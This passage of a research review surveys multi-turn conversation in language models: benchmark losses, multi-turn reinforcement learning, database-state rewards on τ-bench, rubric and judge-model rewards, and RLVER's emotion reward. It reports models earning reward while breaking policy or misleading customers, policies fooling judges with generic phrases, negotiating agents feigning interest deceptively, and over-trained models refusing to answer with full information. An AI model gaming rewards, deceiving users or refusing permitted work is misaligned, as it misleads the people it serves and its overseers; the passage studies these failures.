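| o3 | 86.4 → 53.0 | 92.0 → 35.4 | 89.8 → 60.2 | 40.2 → 21.7 | 81.6 → 63.1 | 30.7 → 26.5 | 64.1% |
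| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 92.1 → 31.5 | 97.0 → 47.5 | 27.0 → 20.0 | 95.5 → 67.3 | 26.1 → 17.2 | 60.8% |

Across all models and tasks, performance fell by a relative average of 39%. The rewording explains little of this drop, since the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models. Laban and colleagues suggest this is because their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. In later turns, a model can treat its own assumptions as part of the user's request.

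### Ability and reliability

The average loss could mean that models no longer know how to do the task, or that they do it less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues computed two quantities from the ten scores $S$ for each instruction:

$$A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is the score in a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. In multi-turn conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. Two people who give a model the same details about the same trip could get very different plans.

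These measures are coarse for the four tasks that score each answer as right or wrong. With ten runs, any instruction that the model solves between two and eight times has $A = 100$ and $U = 100$, so neither number would change if its successes fell from eight to two. The finding therefore means that models can still solve most split tasks some of the time. This is similar to pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeds.

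Reducing randomness in sampling did not restore reliability when instructions were split. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points. On split instructions, it stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

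### Why models get lost

Models often proposed a complete solution before they had enough information, then relied on it too heavily when new details arrived. In the trip example, a model might respond to the €800 limit by choosing a cheaper hotel for the same week in July, then try to fit the May dates into that plan. Laban and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

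Two supplementary experiments suggest that models struggle because they must combine information across turns, not because of the number of turns alone. In one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Neither lost accuracy, since each new sentence left the earlier translations valid. In the other, the researchers split the same 31 instructions into between one and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. The effect therefore does not require a user who reveals information unusually slowly, although these instructions were more complex than average.

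On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it got all the user's information at once and 59.1 when it got the information piece by piece. Adding a final message that restated everything raised the lower score only to 76.6. The model then had all the information in one place, so its earlier replies probably contributed to the remaining gap.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested this on 48 of the split word problems by keeping the user's messages and removing the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems without its earlier replies and 33 with them. Mistral-7B solved 17 without them and 3 with them. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 without them and 41 with them, but that difference was not statistically significant.

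Removing the history does not help on every task, however. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations from Laban and colleagues' benchmark. The average score rose by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool-calling tasks but fell by 13.3 on programming tasks, perhaps because a partly correct program is useful to build on. On the tasks scored right or wrong, the change turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures.

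### Has the gap narrowed?

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The article says the new figure is measured against the bulleted list. Against that baseline, the original loss would have been roughly 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

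Li and colleagues compared older and newer models under identical conditions, which differed slightly from those of the original test. They set the temperature to 0, limited replies to 1,000 tokens and scored only the last answer. Between full instructions and conversation, scores fell by 19.3 points for GPT-4o, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.5 scored highest on full instructions but lost more points than GPT-5.6 Luna, so skill with full instructions did not guarantee skill in conversation.

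Results for more recent models come from different benchmarks. *UserSWE* (2026) evaluates coding agents over several turns with a simulated user. On a separate set of 42 single-turn tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 78.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.3%, but Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the main multi-turn measure. GPT-6-Astra was last of the four leading agents through the third turn but had solved the most tasks by the eighth. *ToolTurns* (2026) tests the use of software tools in dialogue. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on its opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. This difference is weak evidence that conversation lowers performance, because the judge model lacked the tool results from earlier requests and may have marked valid answers down.

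The gap has narrowed only modestly on the tests that measure it directly, and those tests do not include GPT-6-Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

Training can close much more of the gap, at least for small models and simple tasks. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned models to hold off answering and ask for missing details. They then used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. When a model got the pieces of a problem one at a time, it was trained to match the word probabilities it gave for the final answer when it saw all the pieces in one message. On word problems split this way, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching the 71.5% it originally scored with all the pieces at once. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method closed 75 to 100% of the gap. These models could already solve the problems, but not reliably when the information was spread out.

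### Does training on single answers make models worse at conversation?

RLVR usually rewards one answer to one complete prompt, so it gives a policy no practice at revising. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found that this training can even make revision less likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on single answers to mathematics problems, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, asking it to try again after every wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

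After reinforcement learning on single answers, two existing models also gave a new answer in a smaller share of their attempts. The share fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO. This fits the evidence that RLVR can narrow the range of solutions a model finds, which leaves it fewer alternatives when its first answer is wrong.

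Their remedy, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), puts the repeated attempts into training. The state contains the problem, the previous answers and a "try again" after each one. A correct answer ends the attempt and earns a reward, and the policy learns with PPO. One version halves the reward for each extra turn, which cut the number of attempts by about 10% without reducing success. The design also includes a penalty for repetition:

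$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{E}{T}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of different answers, $T$ is the number of turns, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is $0.8\lambda$ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on mathematics problems and on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The success rates within five attempts, in percent, were:

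| Test | Before training | Mathematics, single answers | Mathematics, UFO | HotPotQA, single answers | HotPotQA, UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| TheoremQA, questions on theorems | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| HotPotQA | 7.8 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder questions | 42.2 | 48.3 | 60.9 | 49.3 | 48.9 |

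UFO helped on all five tests after training on mathematics, but the results after training on HotPotQA were mixed. The MMLU gains are also hard to interpret because each question has four options and the model gets five attempts, so a model that never repeats an answer is certain to find the right one, even by guessing.

### A contrary result

Three months later, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with GRPO, either letting it answer only once or telling it when its answer was wrong and letting it try again. With up to eight turns at test time, both kinds of training worked about equally well. When the models had to answer without feedback, those trained on repeated attempts did worse.

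The harm to single answers depended on the reward. In two of their three training schemes, a correct answer on the eighth attempt received the same reward as one on the first, so the policy had little incentive to get the first answer right. The third scheme gave a reward of $1/\log_2(t+1)$ for success on attempt $t$, which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.63 for the second and 0.32 for the eighth. Under this scheme, most of the harm disappeared. UFO's declining reward also encourages early success, which may help explain why Liu, Wang and colleagues found better first answers after multi-turn training.

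The two teams also made different comparisons. UFO's headline gain of up to 14% comes from comparing five attempts with feedback to five independent attempts by the model trained on single answers. Liu, Song and colleagues object that knowing which answers are wrong is an advantage in itself. When Liu, Wang and colleagues gave both models five turns with feedback, the best improvement was a little over 6%. The contrary result is also limited, because its tests used temperature 0, at which eight independent attempts are nearly identical and so measure little more than the first answer.

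The choice of problems probably matters too, because GSM8K is easier than the mathematics in the UFO experiment and leaves less room for second attempts to help. Neither team varied the reward, the algorithm and the problems separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

Liu, Song and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on how much the history adds to what the model knows. They call a task complete in information if

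$$H(X \mid R_n, F) \approx H(X \mid U_1, R_1, \dots, U_n, R_n, F)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $X$ is the correct answer. The left side is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains after seeing only the last response $R_n$ and the feedback $F$ on it. The right side is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the earlier responses $R$ and outside messages $U$. If the two sides are about equal, the earlier exchange has added almost no information about $X$. This happens when the only feedback on a mathematics problem is "try again", since each failure rules out one answer and supplies no new fact. Training on repeated attempts can then teach a model to stop repeating itself, which helps if it tends to do so and has other plausible answers to try. This training cannot supply missing knowledge, and with a poorly chosen reward it can make the first answer worse.

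The Lisbon trip is different because the conversation history contains facts the model needs. "Try again" would mean only that the July plan was unsuitable, while "I have €800" rules out every plan that costs more. Both experiments used fully specified problems, so neither shows how well multi-turn training would teach a model to ask for the budget or rebuild its plan when the user provides the dates.

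The repetition finding also does not establish that RLVR caused the losses on split tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, released before the term RLVR existed, kept only 52.4% of its performance in Laban and colleagues' experiment, a smaller share than DeepSeek-R1 kept. Training on single answers seems to leave an existing weakness in place and add a tendency to repeat wrong answers. Correcting the weakness requires training on conversations where information is missing, with some reward for waiting or asking when it is too early to answer.

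## Which results of a conversation can a program check?

A reward for waiting or asking at the right time needs something in the conversation that a program can check. Four kinds of result qualify, and each check leaves part of the conversation unscored:

| Result | What the program compares | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The state of a database after a service request | The final records with those that a correct solution would leave | Courtesy, needless questions, false statements to the customer |
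| A hidden answer that the model finds by asking | The model's guess with the answer | Wasted questions and lucky guesses |
| A solution after the information arrives in pieces | The last answer with a reference answer or tests | Wrong answers earlier in the conversation |
| A refusal to answer while information is missing | The last reply with a fixed word, such as "Abstain" | Whether the reply identifies the missing fact |

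### The final state of a database

Much customer service ends in a change to a database, such as a refund or a new booking, and a program can compare databases exactly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test based on this idea, with 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. The model uses software tools to look up and change records, and it must follow a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer.

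In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one of the two. She prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the right result is a return of the bottle and nothing else. The reward multiplies two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

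The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64". Neither factor depends on how the model words the rest of its messages or how it looks up records.

This works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the customer's instructions don't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may name a different card in each run, and a correctly handled return will fail the check. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find and fix such ambiguities.

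*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support tasks in which the customer also has to act. The model can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The program then checks conditions such as whether the phone has service. A model that explains the steps badly is likely to fail, so the check indirectly tests some of what the model says. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled the phone itself, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower.

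However, the final state does not show who brought it about. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) therefore uses the shop tasks for its τ²-bench experiments, because the customer in those tasks has no tools and cannot finish the job for the model. A simulated customer can also make a task impossible, for instance by asking for something that contradicts its instructions, and the check then counts the conversation as a failure however well the model did. Barres and colleagues found errors this serious in 12% of shop conversations, 13% of airline conversations and 6% of telephone-support conversations.

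### What a correct database can hide

A model can pass some tasks without doing anything. If a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the model should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A model that says nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it gets the same reward as one that explains the refusal clearly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks.

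The check can also miss broken rules. Yao and colleagues point out that a model could issue a return without the confirmation the policy requires and still earn the full reward. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases in τ-bench conversations by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Between 27% and 78% of the successful conversations contained a violation, such as a false statement about company policy, an invented detail or a customer preference that the model ignored. A judge model assigned most of these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. All three models still got perfect marks for tone.

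Other counts differ because they include different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the actions that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct. That count leaves out what the model told the customer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses τ³-bench, a later version of the test, and reports violations in 123 of 164 runs by one small model and 151 of 163 by another, but those totals include runs that failed anyway.

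Checking the data is safer than relying on a reading of the conversation. Im had people label 120 τ²-bench conversations and found 11 in which the model made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking. A judge model passed at least 10 of the 11, probably because these conversations ended smoothly, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

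### Training on the final state

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the database check as a training reward in *MUA-RL*. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 2,000 example conversations, then trained them with GRPO on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4o played the customer, and the models did eight rollouts per task. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

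They removed the check on what the model tells the customer because it had made learning to use the tools harder for the model. A policy trained this way can earn the full reward on the water-bottle task without mentioning either amount. The reward also didn't favour short conversations, and rollouts grew longer early in training before levelling off at about 21 to 23 turns.

The 32-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, were:

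| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 47.6 | 58.9 | 72.6 |
| τ-bench, airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| τ²-bench, telephone support | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.3 |
| BFCL-V3 Multi Turn, tool use | 19.6 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench Agent, tool use | 72.5 | 76.6 | 82.5 |

The first two rows are scores on the same tasks that the model trained on, so they are weaker evidence of how it handles new requests than the last three. On telephone support, fine-tuning lowered the score, and reinforcement learning then raised it to only 3.5 points above the original model's. Scores on the two tool-use tests rose more, by 8.8 and 10.0 points, partly because of fine-tuning.

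Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on MUA-RL's published data, then trained them on shop and airline tasks with this final-state reward. Across nine sets of tasks from three versions of the benchmark, the average score rose from 22.7% to 34.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 25.4% to 42.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Adding a signal from the customer's next message raised the averages further, to 40.6% and 52.7%, mostly by improving results on telephone support tasks.

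The final-state reward did not help with the banking tasks, however. These tasks come from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) and require the model to find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.1% before reinforcement learning and 3.8% after it. It almost never reached the right final state, so it had few rewards to learn from.

A graded score could help with such tasks. *StateForge* (2026) gives credit for each required change to the data and subtracts credit for unintended ones. Building a realistic database is also difficult. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) avoids building one by having a language model keep track of what the database would contain, but the reward then depends on a learned model again.

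### A hidden answer

Sometimes only the user knows the answer. In the Lisbon example, a simulated user could be given the budget of €800 and the dates in May, and a program could compare them with what the model records after asking. The comparison is exact if the simulated user answers truthfully. UserRL, a framework for training with simulated users, includes guessing games of this sort.

Checking only the final answer rewards a policy for finding it, but not for asking good questions. Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers and the user replies only yes or no. Four questions are enough if each rules out half of the remaining answers. A policy that tries the answers one by one needs 8.4 questions on average but earns the same reward. A policy that guesses without asking anything still earns it one time in 16.

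A penalty for asking questions can easily be too large. A yes-or-no question can at best double the chance of a correct guess. If each question also halves the reward, as each extra turn does in one version of UFO, the two effects cancel. With 16 equally likely answers, the expected reward is 1/16 whether the model asks four perfect questions or none, so the reward doesn't encourage asking. A smaller penalty or a fixed limit on questions would avoid this.

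### When to answer and when to refuse

If the user reveals a task in pieces, the program can check the last answer as it would for a single prompt. This is the simplest way to use a mathematics or code verifier in a conversation, but it gives the model no reason to wait until it has enough information. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLAAR (reinforcement learning with verifiable accuracy and abstention rewards), which also rewards the model for declining to answer when it is too early.

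A training conversation either includes all the pieces of the problem or stops before the last ones arrive. Only the final reply $a$ earns a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{acc}}(a) & \text{if the model has received every piece}\\ r_{\text{abs}}(a) & \text{if some pieces are missing}\end{cases}$$

Both rewards are 0 or 1. The usual mathematics or code verifier sets $r_{\text{acc}}$ by scoring the answer, and a program sets $r_{\text{abs}}$ by searching the reply for the word "Abstain". About one conversation in ten is missing some pieces.

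In one problem, Steve needs enough vines to supply himself and his girlfriend with cherry tomatoes. He eats six a day and she eats three, so together they eat 63 a week. Each vine produces three a week, so they need 21 vines. An untrained model gave a made-up plan for ten plants in its first reply, and its final answer was still 10. The trained model abstained until it had the last piece of information, then answered 21.

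Its refusals were not always well reasoned. It listed the number of vines per plant among the missing facts, which is irrelevant to the solution. The string check still accepts such a reply.

### The curriculum

Long conversations are hard to learn from at first because so few attempts succeed. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the experiment, initially solved 15% of split programming tasks. At that rate, about half of GRPO's groups of four rollouts give no signal. RLAAR therefore starts with easy conversations and makes them longer in three stages:

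1. The policy trains on complete problems in a single message. Its average reward over the last few steps, $\bar r_0$, becomes the baseline.
2. The problems arrive in two pieces. When the average reward reaches $0.8\,\bar r_0$, the number of pieces rises by one, up to five.
3. The number of pieces varies at random between one and five for up to 100 more steps.

The training data came from 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on the tasks that Laban's team had split, in percent:

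| Task | All pieces at once | Pieces over several turns | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 | 82.4 → 94.3 |
| Python | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 58.3 → 70.9 |
| Database queries | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 60.6 → 81.4 |
| Tool calls | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 53.7 |

On average, the share kept rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. The improvement carried over to database queries and, slightly, to tool calls, although the training included neither. When information was missing, the model declined to answer about 73% of the time, up from 33.5% before training. GPT-4o judged which responses were refusals, because untrained models rarely use the exact word "Abstain". Fine-tuning the same model on examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised refusals to 49.0% but left the share kept almost unchanged.

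Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B show how much depends on the proportion of conversations with missing pieces, $m$:

| $m$ | Share of score kept | Refusals when information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 0.1 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 92.8 |

The model became less willing to refuse when it was rewarded for accuracy alone, but when too many training conversations were unsolvable, it refused even when it had all the information it needed. A rough calculation shows why it refused too often. Suppose a fraction $m$ of conversations are unsolvable, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer or for abstaining on an unsolvable conversation. A policy that always abstains earns $m$ on average, while one that always answers and is right on solvable conversations with probability $p$ earns $(1-m)p$. At $m = 0.1$, always abstaining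 earns more only if $p$ is below 11%. At $m = 0.5$, it earns more unless $p$ is 100%.

The pace of the curriculum also mattered. Without the curriculum, the small model kept 63.2% of its score. When it had to match the full baseline before each increase, training took more than 1,000 steps, compared with 90 at the usual threshold, and the result was worse. With the threshold lowered to 60% of the baseline, the model reached the last stage in 40 steps but kept only 40.9% of its score, less than before training.

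RLAAR teaches a model to wait for missing information without teaching it to ask for it. In training, the next piece of information arrives whatever the model writes, so a useful question gets no more reward than the word "Abstain". A traveller who has not thought to mention a budget may need the model to ask about it.

### Why a correct score leaves the language free

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks at Facebook to negotiate in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each was given only its own values for the items, which totaled 10 points for the whole set. An agent's score was the value of the items it received, or zero if the two failed to agree. A program could compute this score without error, but the score did not measure the quality of the conversation that led to it.

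The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other for points. When both agents kept learning during this practice, their language drifted away from human English. The scoring was correct, but it applied only to the final deal. Each word $x_t$ that an agent wrote received the credit

$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's final score, $\mu$ is the average score so far, $T$ is the length of the conversation and $\gamma = 0.95$ gives later words more weight. Nothing here depends on whether the word makes sense. If "hat hat me" leads to the same deal as "Could I have the hat?", both earn the same points. A partner that is also learning can adapt to the garbled version, and then neither agent has a reason to return to English.

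Lewis and colleagues stopped updating the partner, so the learning agent had to keep writing messages that a model of human negotiators would respond to. They also followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on the human conversations, which serves much the same purpose as the drift penalty in RLHF. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which uses the same negotiation task, measures the variety of replies and their likeness to human language separately from the points.

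These measures kept the messages readable, but not honest or pleasant. Some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later as a concession. Others repeated the same demand, or wrote "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Reinforcement learning raised the average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, as the share of negotiations ending in agreement dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. Many people preferred walking away with nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

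## Can a judgement about a conversation count as a verifiable reward?

Many of the people who walked away from Facebook's negotiating agents were reacting to stubbornness, which a count of books and hats doesn't measure. Most conversations have nothing to count. When someone talks through a quarrel with a friend, there is no database change or hidden answer to check. To train a policy on conversations like this, researchers use another language model's judgement of them as the reward.

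### Written criteria

The simplest approach is to ask a judge model for an overall mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replaced this with a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each prompt. The judge gives criterion $j$ a score $c_j$ of 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. With $w_j$ as the weight of each criterion, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

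One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm. The formula and the safe dose are essential criteria, weighted 1.0 each. Three important criteria are weighted 0.7 each, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding the pitfall of overcorrection 0.9. The weights total 5.3.

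A weighted sum lets good presentation make up for a serious mistake. Suppose a reply calculates 780 correctly, shows its working, uses the patient's data and explains what they mean, but then recommends the whole amount instead of the safe dose. It could still meet criteria worth 2.7 and earn a reward of 0.51. GRPO would make this reply less likely if others in its group recommended the safe dose, but if they all made the same mistake, it would reinforce the best-presented ones.

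Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark, which worked better overall. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' criteria to score replies in medical conversations, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on an overall mark without a rubric. A separate experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench prompts held back for testing, shows where the gain came from:

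| What the model trained on | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the overall mark and the best rubric. That is a problem for conversation, where a good reference answer often doesn't exist. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also scored the test replies, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The relative gain was up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, which give more independent evidence because they have fixed answers.

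Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of their method, with one criterion that a program checks against a known answer. The formula is the same, but a program that compares two numbers makes very different kinds of error from a model that decides whether an explanation is adequate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

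A rubric for the Lisbon trip could reward the model for asking about money before it suggests dates. But Gunjal and colleagues trained on single replies in medicine and science, and left dialogue to later work.

### A model that judges its own replies

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used more general criteria to train its Kimi K2 model on open-ended requests. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several replies to a prompt, then judges them in pairs. The core criteria cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone without flattery, and staff wrote others for particular situations. To prevent reward hacking, two further rules forbid a reply from opening with a compliment or explaining why it is good.

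The judge keeps learning during training from the model's attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot expects this to help the judge assess replies that no program can check. The model did well in open-ended tests, with an 85.0% win rate on creative writing in one benchmark, but that result reflects the whole training process, not just the judge.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) offers some support for tying a model's judgement to checked results. A small policy wrote and scored its own criteria for subtasks in a game. Training it on verified successes and failures to write better criteria raised its success rate from 72.3% to 74.8%. A much larger outside model in the same role reached 73.1%. But the game provides verified results for the same task that the criteria describe, whereas Moonshot relies on skill at judging mathematics carrying over to matters such as tone.

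*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) notes that a model that writes its own criteria could earn a high score by choosing a few trivial ones, and therefore also scores the answer against an external rubric.

Even sensible criteria can have side effects. Moonshot's rules penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer, and the company acknowledges that Kimi K2 may sound too certain as a result. For the traveller who has not mentioned a budget, a confident plan could then score higher than a reply admitting that the model lacks the facts.

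### How judges go wrong

A policy makes thousands of attempts during training, so it has many chances to find replies that the judge overrates. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one of their training runs, which collapsed, the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only short, generic opening phrases. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them, even though it was given the correct answer. In later tests, similar replies fooled models from several developers, some of them more than half the time.

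Two common precautions, asking the judge to reason in writing and taking a majority vote of several judgements, did not reliably help. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones. Retraining the judge did work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The error rate fell to nearly zero, even for phrases that were not in the training data, and the judge still agreed closely with people on normal answers. This defence needs clear examples of bad replies, and flattery is harder to label because a compliment is sometimes appropriate.

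*Reward Engine* (2026) notes that judges are also sensitive to the order and presentation of replies. It proposes testing a reward on counterexamples before use, rerunning all earlier tests after each repair, and freezing the reward while it is in use. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) keeps revising the criteria, replacing any that apply to nearly every attempt and so cannot separate good attempts from bad ones. A frozen reward keeps scores comparable over time but gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Revising the criteria avoids that problem but requires a separate way to know which attempts succeeded, which that paper's agent tasks have and a conversation about a quarrel usually lacks.

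### RLVER and the emotion score

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent took a different approach in *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards). Their method uses the simulated user as the judge, and the reward is that user's simulated emotional state at the end of the conversation.

The simulated user comes from SAGE, an earlier Tencent test of emotional support that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. A language model plays a person with a personality, a detailed problem and a hidden aim, such as getting advice or hearing praise for something they did. The description also sets out which kinds of reply will improve or worsen the person's mood. After each reply from the policy, the simulator works through these steps:

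1. It considers what the reply is trying to convey and whether that fits the hidden aim.
2. It writes down the person's thoughts and feelings about the reply.
3. It changes the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
4. It writes the person's next message in keeping with the new mood.

If $e_T$ is the emotion score after the last turn, the reward for the whole conversation is

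$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

A conversation that ends at 64 therefore earns 0.64. It can end early if the person is fully satisfied or the score falls too low. Otherwise it runs for at most ten turns, although an appendix gives the limit as eight.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others, the Sentient Benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both by default. They used PPO or GRPO, and either required the policy to reason in writing before each reply or let it answer directly. The simulated user did not see the reasoning as part of the conversation. These were the scores:

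| Training | Sentient Benchmark | Casual chat | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 37.8 | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 53.4 | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 49.2 | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

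The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark at the time with 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. Scores for mathematics and instruction following changed by less than three points, so the training did little damage to other skills. The gain on casual chat, which also used an emotion score, was only 24.3 points, compared with 65.9.

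### Written reasoning and a harsher user

Written reasoning helped most with PPO. On a sample of 30 test scenarios, the run with reasoning scored 79.7, while the run with direct replies suffered what Wang and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse and scored 56.7. They found that policies without reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic reassurance. A judge model rated the policy with reasoning higher for empathy and insight, and the one with direct replies higher for practical solutions.

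Another difference between the two sets of instructions complicates the comparison. Only the policy that answered directly was told to write brief, colloquial replies with interjections, which may have encouraged the generic style.

Wang and colleagues also built a harsher simulated user, one that never reveals its aim and responds well only when a reply addresses it. It reacted positively to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the standard user. Training with the harsher user gave worse results, even when the same harsher user did the testing:

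| Training with PPO | Score with the standard user | Score with the harsher user |
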